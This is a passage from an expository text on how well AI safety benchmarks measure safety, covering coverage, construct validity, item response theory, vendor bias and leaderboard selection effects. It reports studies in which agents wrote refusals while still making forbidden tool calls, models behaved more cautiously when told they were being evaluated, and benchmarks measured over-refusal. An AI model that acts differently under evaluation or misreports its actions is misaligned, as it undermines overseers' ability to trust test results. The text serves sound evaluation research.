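The answer depends on who is on the panel. Of the studies that Schang and colleagues reviewed, 48% involved care providers and 39% involved patients. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes what can happen when the eventual users have little influence. Blagec and colleagues compared the tasks clinicians said they wanted AI to do with existing clinical benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks did not meet the clinicians' needs, and the tasks clinicians wanted most urgently had no benchmark.

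### How benchmark builders choose their items

Bean and colleagues give the broadest picture of current practice. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and narrowed them with a keyword search and help from a language model. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark and answered a fixed list of questions about each. Reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Most of the benchmarks in it test abilities such as reasoning, and only about 8% concern alignment, the category that includes harmlessness.

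Of the papers, 78% defined what they meant to measure. Nobody can check the coverage of the rest, because there is no definition to compare the test items with. About half of the concepts had no widely agreed definition, and the reviewers give harmlessness as a typical example. More than half of the benchmarks (253) were designed to measure only part of what their own definition included. That is reasonable if the publisher makes it clear, but a buyer who sees only a score for "harmlessness" will not know which part it covers.

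The reviewers also recorded how builders picked their items. Of the builders, 55% used targeted sampling for at least some items, mapping out the possible tasks and choosing items from across the map. This is close to following a test plan. Only 17% drew any items at random from a defined range of tasks. At least 27% took some or all of their items from datasets that were easy to obtain, and 12% relied on such convenience sampling alone.

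Convenience sampling brings in the priorities of whoever made the original dataset. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's result on it does not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. A safety benchmark built from attacks posted online would have a similar problem, because people share clever or funny attacks, and these may not be the ones most likely to occur in a bank or a clinic.

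*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) found that six well-known benchmarks omitted some harms and covered others in the wrong proportions. The researchers compared 194,955 questions from these benchmarks with the 22 capabilities and tendencies that, according to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, could make a model dangerous. A language model labelled the questions after the researchers had checked its labels against human experts' labels on a sample of 597. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact. Only 31 questions concerned cyberattacks, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Five of the 22 categories, including evading human oversight, had no questions.

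These numbers exaggerate the problem for dedicated safety tests. More than half of the questions come from MMLU, a set of exam questions that was not designed to test safety, and the labelling often treated ordinary factual questions as tests of hallucination. The study is better evidence that developers cannot use familiar general benchmarks to show compliance with a safety code.

### Known and unknown risks

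Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them with a matrix from risk management, which separates risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them. A jailbreak, in the first row below, is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards.

| Type of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns: confirmed risks that researchers already monitor | 170 | A fixed list of jailbreaks |
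| Known unknowns: risks that researchers expect but do not yet understand well | 33 | An automated search for new jailbreaks |
| Unknown knowns: documented problems that safety researchers seldom test for | 5 | Errors on data unlike the training data |
| Unknown unknowns: risks that nobody foresaw | 2 | Herd behaviour among several AI agents |

Four out of five benchmarks test only for risks that their builders had already specified. The exact counts come from hand coding and are presented as indicative, but the imbalance is too large for coding errors to explain.

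Their first three recommendations (R1 to R3) address this. Under R1, builders should state which risks a benchmark includes and excludes, and the kind of deployment it is meant for. Only 72 of the 210 (34%) specify this. A builder could say, for example, that a jailbreak benchmark does not test manipulation over several turns of conversation. R1 takes the least work of the three and is the most useful to a buyer, who could compare the exclusions with the intended use before looking at any score.

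Under R2, builders should go beyond fixed prompts. They can use programs that keep altering a prompt until a safeguard fails, tests written by a language model, or trials with several agents at once. They can also invite outsiders to submit failures they have found. These methods suit developers better than buyers, at least at first. An attack refined against one model may be unusually hard for that model, so for a fair comparison, builders have to turn the failures they find into a fixed set of test items and give every model the same set.

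Under R3, builders should treat familiar machine-learning problems as safety problems. A model often performs worse on data unlike its training data, and Yu and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks rarely test for this. This matters to a buyer whose customers write in a regional dialect or about a product released last month.

### A worked example: a customer-service agent

Suppose an energy supplier wants an AI agent that can answer customers' messages, look up accounts, change customers' details and issue refunds. Before looking at any scores, the supplier's legal, security and customer-service staff list the harms they fear and divide 100 points among those harms. They then read a benchmark of 400 harmful requests, each a single message to a model without tools, and decide how much of each harm the benchmark covers.

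| Harm | Weight | What the benchmark tests | Weight covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing a customer's data to someone else | 40 | Nothing that involves customer records | 0 |
| Unauthorised actions, such as refunds to a fraudster | 30 | Nothing that involves tools | 0 |
| Harmful advice | 20 | Dangerous requests (10 points), but not wrong answers to ordinary questions about gas leaks or wiring (10 points) | 10 |
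| Abusive or hateful replies | 10 | Requests for abusive language | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 20 |

The benchmark covers a fifth of what the supplier cares about. If Model A scores 98% on it and Model B scores 94%, A's four-point lead is worth only 0.8 points on the supplier's own scale. B would be better overall if it beat A by more than one percentage point on the remaining 80%, which nobody has tested.

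The first two rows contain zeros because an agent can refuse in words and still carry out the action, even though a refusal benchmark probably includes some requests for private information or help with fraud. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models access to simulated tools and found that all six sometimes wrote a refusal while making the forbidden request to the database. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which used 2,304 prompts and 20 forbidden actions, also found that refusal in text did not reliably carry over to tool use.

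The two behaviours are partly linked. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), training some models to refuse in writing also made them withhold harmful tool calls, but it made others stop using the tool even for harmless requests. Cartagena and Teixeira also counted attempts, some of which the supplier's own access controls might block. The supplier could therefore give the benchmark partial credit, say a quarter of the weight for disclosure. Coverage would then rise to 30%, leaving most of the weight untested.

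The supplier can correct the proportions by replacing the publisher's weights with its own, without writing any new items. This is possible only if the publisher reports results by type of harm, but roughly 80% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave scores for subsets of items.

Reweighting cannot add the missing harms, so the supplier needs a test for them that includes invented customer records, working tools and conversations in which a fraudster gradually builds a false identity. It may have trouble finding an existing one, since 68% of the safety benchmarks in the survey by Yu and colleagues use only isolated, single-turn exchanges.

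### Whether safety has a domain to cover

This method assumes that someone can say what belongs in the domain, but people disagree about what safety includes. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), there was considerable tension in the negotiations on the EU's code of practice over whether "systemic risk" should mean mainly extreme dangers to society or should give equal weight to others, such as violations of fundamental rights. The compromise acknowledges five broad sets of risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but the code's list of specified risks has only four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A benchmark that covers those four thoroughly would satisfy one side but omit much of what the other considers important.

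A buyer avoids most of this disagreement because its planned use of the system defines the domain the test must cover. The energy supplier knows who will write to the agent, what records the agent can open and which laws apply, so it does not have to decide whether loss of control is a more serious subject than discrimination. Its staff may still argue about the weights, but they can check whether the argument would change their decision. If they moved ten points from disclosure to abusive replies, the benchmark would cover 30% of the weight instead of 20%, and they would still need another test.

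The reply works less well for public comparisons, whose readers have different uses for the models, and for central purchasers such as GSA, which tests models for dozens of agencies. A publisher can choose a fixed list of hazards, as the industry consortium MLCommons does for its AILuminate benchmark, but the score then supports claims only about that list. Separate results for each harm are more useful because readers can apply their own weights.

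*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a system that comes close to this. Its developers linked 19 public benchmarks to specific harms, and those harms to the four risks in the EU code. They needed the middle step because the legal categories are broad while most benchmarks test something narrow. A buyer could use the same list of harms to connect a benchmark to a test plan. The links still depend on judgement, since the team chose the benchmarks it thought gave the clearest evidence for each risk.

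### Harms that nobody has listed

A test plan cannot include a harm that nobody has thought of. Adding items does not help, because they come from the same list of harms, and a panel of experts may miss the same harms. The 20% in the supplier's table is therefore a share of the harms its staff could name. The share of all possible harms is unknown and probably smaller.

Yu and colleagues accept that nobody can list unknown risks, but argue that open-ended exploration can uncover some of them. For instance, researchers who had language models write large numbers of test questions discovered behaviours that became worse as models grew larger. Yu and colleagues also suggest borrowing safety margins from engineering. A buyer would treat the failure rate on a benchmark as a minimum and assume that the real rate is higher by some factor. They propose basing that factor on expert judgement and the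 field's tolerance for risk, so buyers have no standard figure to use.

The supplier can also limit the damage from anything its plan has missed. It could start with a few hundred customers, cap refunds at a small amount and have staff read the conversations. If the agent does something nobody expected, such as telling a customer's former partner, who asked about the bill, that the customer has moved out, the supplier can add that harm to the plan and test every candidate model for it.

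## Construct validity: whether one score stands for one attribute

A benchmark can cover every harm on a buyer's list and still produce a score that is hard to interpret. Suppose a vendor's model scores 90 for refusing harmful requests and a rival's scores 80. The gap may reflect a difference in a single attribute, readiness to refuse, as a buyer will naturally assume. It could also come from a batch of items about song lyrics, or from a multiple-choice format that the rival's model handles badly.

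Measurement specialists call the attribute a construct. A score has construct validity to the degree that differences in the score reflect differences in the construct. Experts can judge content validity by reading the items, but researchers also need responses from many models to judge construct validity, because models may pass two similar-looking items for different reasons.

### Two accounts of construct validity

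Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for attributes such as intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a test of such an attribute has to fit into a "nomological network", the set of laws that connect the attribute to other concepts and to observations. Borsboom explains in his doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), that on this view the attribute gets its meaning from the network and doesn't have to refer to anything real. A network for refusal might include the laws that safety training increases it, that jailbreaks reduce it and that it has little to do with skill at chess. Researchers would validate a refusal test by checking whether its scores followed these laws.

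Samuel Messick later treated validity as one overall judgement of how well the evidence supports an interpretation of the scores. Validity in this sense is a matter of degree and belongs to the interpretation. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) lists the kinds of evidence that count, including how well the items cover the attribute, whether the scores agree with other tests and whether they predict an outside result. Messick also counted the social consequences of using the score. If regulators relied on a safety benchmark and developers responded by training on its items without addressing the real dangers, that would be evidence against using it.

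*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. This makes validity a property of the test itself. Borsboom also doubts that psychology has networks precise enough for Cronbach and Meehl's purpose, and calls what it has "nomological sketchwork". When researchers asked theorists to define intelligence, each gave a slightly different answer. AI safety concepts such as harmlessness also lack an agreed definition.

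The accounts differ when two attributes are correlated. Suppose that, in a group of models, the larger ones both reason better and refuse more harmful requests. Scores on a reasoning test would then correlate with refusal, and someone who looked only at correlations might take it for a refusal test. But if removing the safety training from one of these models made it answer harmful requests and left its reasoning score unchanged, that would show that refusal doesn't cause the reasoning score, so the test doesn't measure refusal. A follower of Cronbach and Meehl could reach the same conclusion by adding this experiment to the evidence, but the causal account makes it the central test. Truong and Koyejo note that such clean experiments are rare. They should be easier with AI models than with people, although training that changes refusal will often change other things too.

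Messick's account suits a purchase better in one respect, because it ties validity to a particular use. The causal account helps prevent a different mistake, that of collecting supportive correlations for an attribute nobody has shown to exist. A buyer can ask for both kinds of support, and much of the evidence for each is how models' results on different tests and items correlate.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

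Two tests of the same attribute should agree about which models have more of it (convergent validity), and tests of different attributes should agree less (discriminant validity). Researchers usually express agreement as a correlation, which ranges from 1 (both tests put the models in the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the orders are opposite).

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined the two ideas in 1959. They recommended measuring several attributes, each by several methods, because tests can also agree simply because they use the same method. For refusal and truthfulness, with multiple-choice and free-response versions of each test, they would expect this pattern:

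| Pair of tests | Attribute | Method | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (multiple choice) and refusal (free response) | Same | Different | High |
| Refusal (multiple choice) and truthfulness (multiple choice) | Different | Same | Lower |
| Refusal (multiple choice) and truthfulness (free response) | Different | Different | Lowest |

If the two multiple-choice tests agreed more closely than the two refusal tests, the scores would depend more on how models handle the format than on how readily they refuse.

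A low correlation between two refusal tests is hard to interpret. Truong and Koyejo say that if two tests of the same attribute produce uncorrelated scores, at least one has poor construct validity. But the builders may have used the same word for two different attributes. A benchmark of requests for malware and a benchmark of requests for copyrighted lyrics could each be a good test of something, and the mistake would be to call both "refusal" and treat them as interchangeable.

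### Item response theory

Correlations between whole benchmarks cannot show whether a single benchmark mixes several attributes. For that, researchers use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing that describes how likely each test-taker is to pass each item. A common version is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where P is the probability that a model responds safely to an item, θ (theta) is how much of the attribute the model has, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates models with more of the attribute from models with less. The function σ turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, large positive numbers approach 100% and large negative numbers approach 0%.

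The formula subtracts the item's difficulty from the model's level, multiplies the difference by the item's discrimination and converts the result into the probability that the model passes the item. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 1, and two models are at levels 0 and 2. If the item's discrimination is 1, the models pass it with probabilities of 27% and 73%. If its discrimination is 3, the probabilities are 5% and 95%, so a single response tells the two models apart much more reliably. Researchers estimate the levels, difficulties and discriminations together from a table of which models passed which items.

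The formula gives each model only one θ, and researchers can test whether one is enough. Suppose models refuse 95% of weapons requests but only 60% of fraud requests. The fraud items may be harder, in which case the models that do best on weapons should also do best on fraud. Or refusing fraud may be a separate attribute, in which case some models will do well on weapons and poorly on fraud, and others the reverse. A higher b for the fraud items can explain the first pattern but not the second. Researchers fit the data once with a single θ per model and once with several, then check which version better predicts responses they set aside.

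### Eight safety benchmarks and three attributes

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the method to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items, using responses from up to 192 chat models. Five of the benchmarks consist of harmful requests. The others test truthfulness, the handling of health requests, and over-refusal. Over-refusal items, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen program, are harmless but resemble harmful requests.

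The researchers first estimated a separate θ for each model on each benchmark. Then, using only the 134 models that had a valid mark on every item, they ran a factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying factors that could explain why results on some benchmarks are correlated. If a single safety attribute lay behind all eight benchmarks, one factor should have explained most of the variation. One factor explained 47%, two together explained 69% and three together explained 77%.

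HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, all sets of harmful requests, formed a group that the researchers called refusal strictness. Models' scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were strongly correlated (0.89). Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench-Hard, on which a high score means that a model answers harmless requests. Models that refused more harmful requests therefore also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Truthfulness formed a separate factor that was almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01).

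This trade-off makes a plain average of the eight benchmarks misleading. Suppose a developer trains a model to be more cautious, and it gains ten points on each of the three similar refusal benchmarks but loses 20 points on OR-Bench-Hard. With the other scores unchanged, the average rises by 1.25 points, although the model now refuses far more innocent questions. The average rises because it counts the attribute shared by the three similar benchmarks three times and over-refusal only once. However, the correlations are well short of −1, so some models could do comparatively well on both refusal and over-refusal benchmarks.

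The grouping of the other benchmarks is less clear. Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should refuse, fell into the same group as the truthfulness test. AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, fell into a group with the health benchmark, which the researchers labelled contextual harm. AdvBench and the health benchmark are the only two of the eight that are scored by a program that searches responses for fixed phrases, so they may group together partly because of how they are scored.

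Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their factor names are summaries, not validated constructs, and that their data cannot settle whether there are two factors or three. Their sample was smaller than is usual in studies of people. The case against a single factor is much stronger than the case for exactly these three. The researchers also present no evidence that any of the factors predicts how safely a model behaves once a customer is using it.

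### Benchmarks that share a label

A larger set of benchmarks allows a better check of whether tests agree because they measure the same attribute or because they use the same method. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 on capabilities such as reasoning and 39 on safety. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same label, such as "refusal", "bias" or "privacy", and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They left eight benchmarks out of the main analysis, four because the best models scored barely higher than middling ones and four because formatting problems had distorted the rankings.

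Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models similarly, but safety benchmarks with the same label often didn't. Among those labelled refusal, bias or safety detection (recognising unsafe content), the correlations varied widely and were frequently close to zero or negative. A buyer who compares two models using a different refusal benchmark for each may therefore be comparing different attributes. These correlations fit the smaller study, in which benchmarks of harmful requests fell into three different groups.

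Desai and colleagues checked the result on individual items. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-out responses first from one shared θ per model and then from a separate θ for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by how often the prediction gave a passed item a higher probability than a failed one. Among pairs with the same label, separate values raised this figure by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety benchmarks. The improvement was largest, at 0.062, when one benchmark tested refusal and the other over-refusal.

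The researchers sorted benchmarks labelled as reasoning, comprehension or refusal into three formats: multiple choice, free responses that must match a fixed answer, and free responses marked by a language model. Sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a label (0.275 against 0.138). When they used only two formats, marked by a language model or not, sharing a label no longer predicted greater similarity. In bias tests, too, results for race and gender within one benchmark were closer than results for gender on two different benchmarks. Campbell and Fiske's method is meant to expose this pattern, and judges' marking errors are one possible cause.

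Some individual benchmarks also seem to measure something other than the attribute they are labeled with. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, may tell a model only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then ask who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. On average, BBQ accuracy had a 0.15 higher correlation with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ also provides a separate bias score, but developers more commonly report accuracy, often as the only bias result they publish for a new commercial model.

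In another bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, a model uses a list of facts about a person, including race and sex, to predict whether they earn more than $50,000. Larger differences between groups worsen the model's score, so a model with more accurate information about income inequality may score worse. The test's rankings correlated more strongly with those of knowledge benchmarks than with those of other bias tests. OR-Bench passed the same check, as its results agreed far more with those of other over-refusal tests than with those of any type of capability test.

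Ren and colleagues reported in 2024 that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed their general capability. Desai and colleagues later found that benchmarks labelled ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks that shared their label. Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks did not follow this pattern. If a privacy score mostly reflects capability, a buyer who has already checked a model's capability learns little about privacy from that score.

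Builders of safety benchmarks often describe their aims vaguely, so the labels are broad, and a broad concept can have several legitimate parts whose scores don't agree. The researchers therefore do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. The study didn't remove the effect of general ability, which may drive results on many benchmarks, and it covers only single exchanges that a program or model can mark. Its main findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024, so they are unlikely to be specific to one generation.

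### A closer look at HarmBench

A refusal benchmark that disagrees with others might still measure one clear attribute. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for such an attribute in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University. Its score is the plain average of five benchmarks (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, *HELM Safety*). Four include harmful requests. The fifth, BBQ, is scored mainly by accuracy, so a fifth of the average may partly reflect reasoning.

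Stewart and colleagues adopted the causal account of validity and began with its condition that the attribute must exist. They used results from June 2026 for 81 models. On three of the four benchmarks with harmful requests, the models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, which left too little difference between models to analyse. Kaiyom and colleagues had warned at the launch that high scores pointed to saturation, where nearly every model passes a test. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, still had enough variation.

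HarmBench, as used in HELM Safety, has three types of item: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests embedded in a longer scenario and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text, after the researchers dropped two items. The researchers compared versions of IRT by how well they predicted responses that had been held back. The best version with one θ per model had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322, while a version with a separate θ for each type of item had an error of 0.258. This means the typical probability given to the actual response rose from about 72% to 77%. The version with three θs per model did better in all five random divisions of the data. A version that instead divided the items into seven subjects, such as cybercrime and harassment, predicted about equally well.

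Refusing direct requests correlated strongly with refusing requests in a scenario (0.79). Copyright scores correlated less with these two, at 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training. When they removed the copyright items, keeping the two remaining types separate still improved the predictions, but by much less (from 0.293 to 0.278).

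The mixture can matter a great deal to a buyer. One model might pass 180 of the direct items, 80 of the scenario items and 20 of the copyright items, while another passes 140, 50 and 90. Both would pass 280 items and score 70%. A bank worried about fraud would probably want the first model, and a publisher worried about lawsuits might prefer the second, but the total would not help either of them choose.

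The study shows that the scores reflect more than one attribute, but it doesn't establish how many. Its 81 models are a convenience sample, and models from the same developer share training methods, so they are not independent test-takers. Two language models marked the responses, and an item counted as passed only if both gave it full marks. Results could differ under HarmBench's original marking system. The researchers also didn't test whether refusal causes the scores, though there is little reason to test a single attribute as the cause when the evidence points to several.

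### Items that favour one developer's models

IRT can also be used to check whether particular items are fair to vendors. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if models from different developers pass it at different rates despite having the same overall level of the attribute. Matching on the overall level is essential because a general tendency of one company's models to refuse more often could otherwise be mistaken for a fault in the items.

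Suppose ten models from each of two developers have about the same refusal level. On one item, nine of the first developer's models pass and one fails, while five of the second developer's models pass and five fail. The odds of passing are 9 to 1 for the first group and 1 to 1 for the second, so the odds ratio is 9. Without DIF, it would be about 1. The Mantel-Haenszel method, which Stewart and colleagues used, makes this comparison within each band of similar models and then combines the results.

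One study compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench. When it matched models on a single overall refusal score, 13 of the 398 items showed a difference between the two groups that was too large to attribute to chance. When it matched them on their score for the relevant type of item instead, only one item did. A second statistical method found 17 such items with the overall score and two with the score for the relevant type.

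Stewart and colleagues leave open two explanations for the 13 items. The items may have been fair all along, and the single score may have matched the wrong models. Two models may refuse equally often overall yet differ on copyright, and the copyright items will then seem to favour one of them. But the closer matching uses the same items that are under suspicion, so it can also absorb a real difference between developers. With so few models, the result justifies inspecting those items but does not prove that HarmBench favours a vendor.

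A difference in average scores is not enough to show DIF. In the same study, models available only through their developers' services scored 0.776 on average, against 0.507 for models that anyone can download, but the gap was spread across the whole benchmark and no item showed DIF between the two groups.

### Models that respond unusually

A check related to DIF looks for models, rather than items, that don't fit the pattern. For example, a model might pass difficult items and fail easy ones, even though its total score is unremarkable. In human testing, this can indicate cheating or careless answers. In safety testing, it can mean that the model recognised some items as a test and behaved more cautiously than usual, so its score reflects that recognition rather than how readily it ordinarily refuses.

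Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this by using a system prompt to tell models that they were under evaluation and should be as careful as possible. The check caught 90% of runs in which the extra caution applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, and 97% of runs in which it applied only when a trigger phrase appeared, using a threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. It caught only 35% of runs in which a model was more careful on every item, because such a model looks like one that is simply strict. Comparing the model's results with its own earlier ones caught 84% of those runs. The models in this experiment were following instructions, and a model trained to hide its behaviour might be harder to detect.

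### Composites that have no single attribute

All these tests assume that the items or benchmarks behind a score should correlate, but in some good measures they don't have to. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, adds up marks for breathing, heart rate, muscle tone, reflexes and colour. Blotenberg, Schang and Boywitt (2022), in *Should indicators be correlated?*, point out that the score is useful whether or not these five parts correlate. A baby with good colour and a weak heartbeat needs attention, and the mismatch between the two signs doesn't make either a bad measure.

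Statisticians distinguish two measurement models. In a reflective model, an underlying attribute causes the results, so they should correlate. General intelligence, for example, is supposed to cause scores on tests of reasoning and memory. In a formative model, the parts together make up the thing being measured, and they need not correlate. "Formative" in this sense is unrelated to formative use, and buyers who rank vendors by a composite score from a formative model are making summative use of it.

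Blotenberg and colleagues argue that quality of care is usually formative, since a hospital may treat patients effectively but rudely. Overall AI safety looks formative too, because a model that protects private data isn't necessarily good at refusing weapons requests, though a buyer may want both. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score as an exception to their own approach, and Stewart and colleagues accept that a total score across different behaviours can be enough for some purposes.

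Statistical checks can even harm a composite of this kind. Blotenberg and colleagues describe a questionnaire about living with asthma for which statistical criteria alone would have removed several items that mattered a great deal to patients. Similarly, a builder who dropped every safety test that didn't correlate with the others might remove the only one about a rare and serious harm.

The reply therefore holds for a score that its publisher presents as a summary of several behaviours. It doesn't justify including a part that measures the wrong thing. If BBQ accuracy reflects reasoning more than bias, it is a poor choice for the bias part of a composite, just as a faulty heart monitor would spoil an Apgar score. The reply also doesn't support the claim that one model has more of a single attribute than another.

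Changing the parts of a formative composite changes what the score means, so every model has to take the same tests. If one attribute caused all the results, a publisher could leave out a few benchmarks and still measure the same thing. Until 2021, the US government's star ratings for hospitals combined different measures for different hospitals, and hospitals that reported more measures were less likely to get five stars. In Germany, changing the set of indicators moved some hospitals from the top half of a ranking to the bottom half. Good results on the harms in a composite are also weak evidence about harms outside it, because the results don't share a single cause.

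### Justifying the weights

When one attribute causes the results, the correlations among them help determine how much weight each should get. *Composite Measures of Health Care Provider Performance* (Shwartz, Restuccia and Rosen, 2015) explains that this is not possible for a formative composite, in which the results define the attribute. Someone has to choose the weights, and anyone who publishes the score should explain that choice to its readers.

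The choice of weights is easy to miss in HarmBench. About a quarter of its items concern copyright, so copyright gets about a quarter of the weight when the average is read as a composite. That weight may be sensible for a publisher, but the number of items doesn't justify it.

Many publishers weight every part of a score equally. Shwartz and colleagues accept this as the usual default when nobody has a strong case for other weights, but show that it rewards some improvements more than others. In their example, a hospital has 20 harmful events among 100 patients at risk of one kind, 40 among 60 at risk of a second kind and 20 among 40 at risk of a third. The average of the three rates is 0.456. Preventing ten events among the 100 patients reduces it to 0.422, while preventing ten among the 40 reduces it to 0.372, so the hospital can improve its score most by working on the smallest group.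 Similarly, if an AI developer's score averages a 400-item benchmark and a 100-item benchmark, fixing an item in the shorter one would improve the score four times as much as fixing an item in the longer one.

Weighting by how often events occur has problems too. The composite of AHRQ's Patient Safety Indicators used such weights, and critics objected that they treated every type of event as equally harmful. A component's stated weight can also differ from its real influence. If an average includes three saturated benchmarks, those three add almost the same amount to nearly every model's score, so the remaining benchmarks largely decide the ranking.

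The choice matters most where the parts conflict, as refusal and over-refusal do. Take two hypothetical models with scores out of 100 for three behaviours:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 95 | 85 |
| Truthfulness | 70 | 80 |
| Answering harmless requests | 60 | 85 |
| Composite with equal weights | 75.0 | 83.3 |
| Composite with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 89.0 | 84.5 |

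Model B is well ahead when refusal, truthfulness and answering harmless requests are weighted equally. If refusal is given more weight and the other two split the rest equally, Model A overtakes Model B when refusal reaches about 64% of the total. A publisher could report that figure alongside the ranking. Buyers would then only have to decide whether refusal deserves more or less than 64%, which is easier than defending an exact weight.

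Buyers can choose between the models by estimating what each score would mean in their own setting. Suppose the energy supplier expects 100 harmful requests a month, such as how to bypass a meter, and 2,000 harmless ones that look suspicious, such as how to kill a pilot light. If the benchmark results carry over, Model A would answer five of the harmful requests and wrongly refuse 800 of the harmless ones. Model B would answer 15 and wrongly refuse 300. Leaving truthfulness aside, the supplier should choose Model A only if preventing one harmful answer is worth at least 50 unnecessary refusals. It might accept 50 unnecessary refusals to stop the model from sharing a neighbour's address, but some of the customers refused could be asking how to shut off a leaking gas pipe.

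## Selection bias: which models, tests and results enter the comparison

Selection bias is a systematic error that comes from which models, versions, items, runs or results enter a comparison. If a vendor runs its model on a refusal benchmark ten times and reports only the best result, the published score will tend to be too high, even if the items cover the right harms and the judge marks every response correctly. Measurement bias comes from how evaluators elicit and mark the responses. If a judge mistakes one developer's long, polite refusals for harmful answers, that developer's score will be too low even if it reports every run.

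A buyer who suspects a marking error can ask someone else to mark the responses again. This won't reveal selection bias, because the marks may all be right and the evidence is in the runs that the vendor left out.

### Case mix in hospitals and schools

Hospital comparisons need risk adjustment because a difference in patients (the "case mix") can pass for a difference in care. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League tables and their limitations*, illustrate the usual correction with New York State's published records on heart bypass surgeons. State analysts used each patient's risk factors to estimate the chance of death, then added up these chances to get an expected death rate for each surgeon. The adjusted rate is

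(observed rate / expected rate) × state average

with a state average of 2.99%. One surgeon lost 3.26% of patients and another lost 2.49%, so the second looks better. But the first had sicker patients, with an expected rate of 4.06% against 2.17%. After adjustment the rates are 2.40% and 3.43%, and the order reverses. Chance could explain a gap of this size, but the adjustment still changes which surgeon a patient would prefer.

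Adjustment works only for differences that someone has recorded. Critics said the severity measures didn't fully allow for patients' social background. Hospital death rates for heart attacks may also depend more on which patients reach the hospital alive than on the care they receive there.

The people and institutions being compared often also supply the data used for the adjustment. After New York's programme began, the share of patients with reported congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991. Each such diagnosis raises a surgeon's expected death rate and so lowers the adjusted rate. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter concluded that rankings, even after adjustment, could be used to identify institutions for closer study but not to reach a verdict on any of them.

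AI evaluators avoid the problem of case mix if they give every model the same items. But developers and evaluators still choose what to compare, and the effects of those choices can be mistaken for differences in safety.

### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard later renamed LMArena and then Arena. It ranks models by users' preferences, not by safety. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operator calculates scores with the Bradley-Terry statistical model, which adjusts for the strength of each model's opponents. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

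Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests directly from the site in early 2025 and traced anonymous entries to their developers. They found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. A developer could test several variants privately and publish a score only for the one it released.

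The researchers then tried the method themselves by submitting two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models between them. Two different candidates for a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. A developer that published only the higher score would have gained several places, in the first case without any improvement to the model. Two pairs are too few to show how much Meta or Google gained, and the researchers could not see the scores of those companies' private variants.

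The operator's decisions about which models to keep also affect the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that the operator had, without notice, almost stopped entering 205 of the 243 public models in contests, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the 205, 64% were models that anyone can download. The Bradley-Terry model compares models partly through shared opponents, so there is less evidence for ranking a model that no longer meets current rivals.

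Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. The study grew out of Cohere's complaint that its model appeared too rarely. The researchers disclosed both facts, which readers should consider along with the operator's interest in defending its ranking.

### The arithmetic of picking the best

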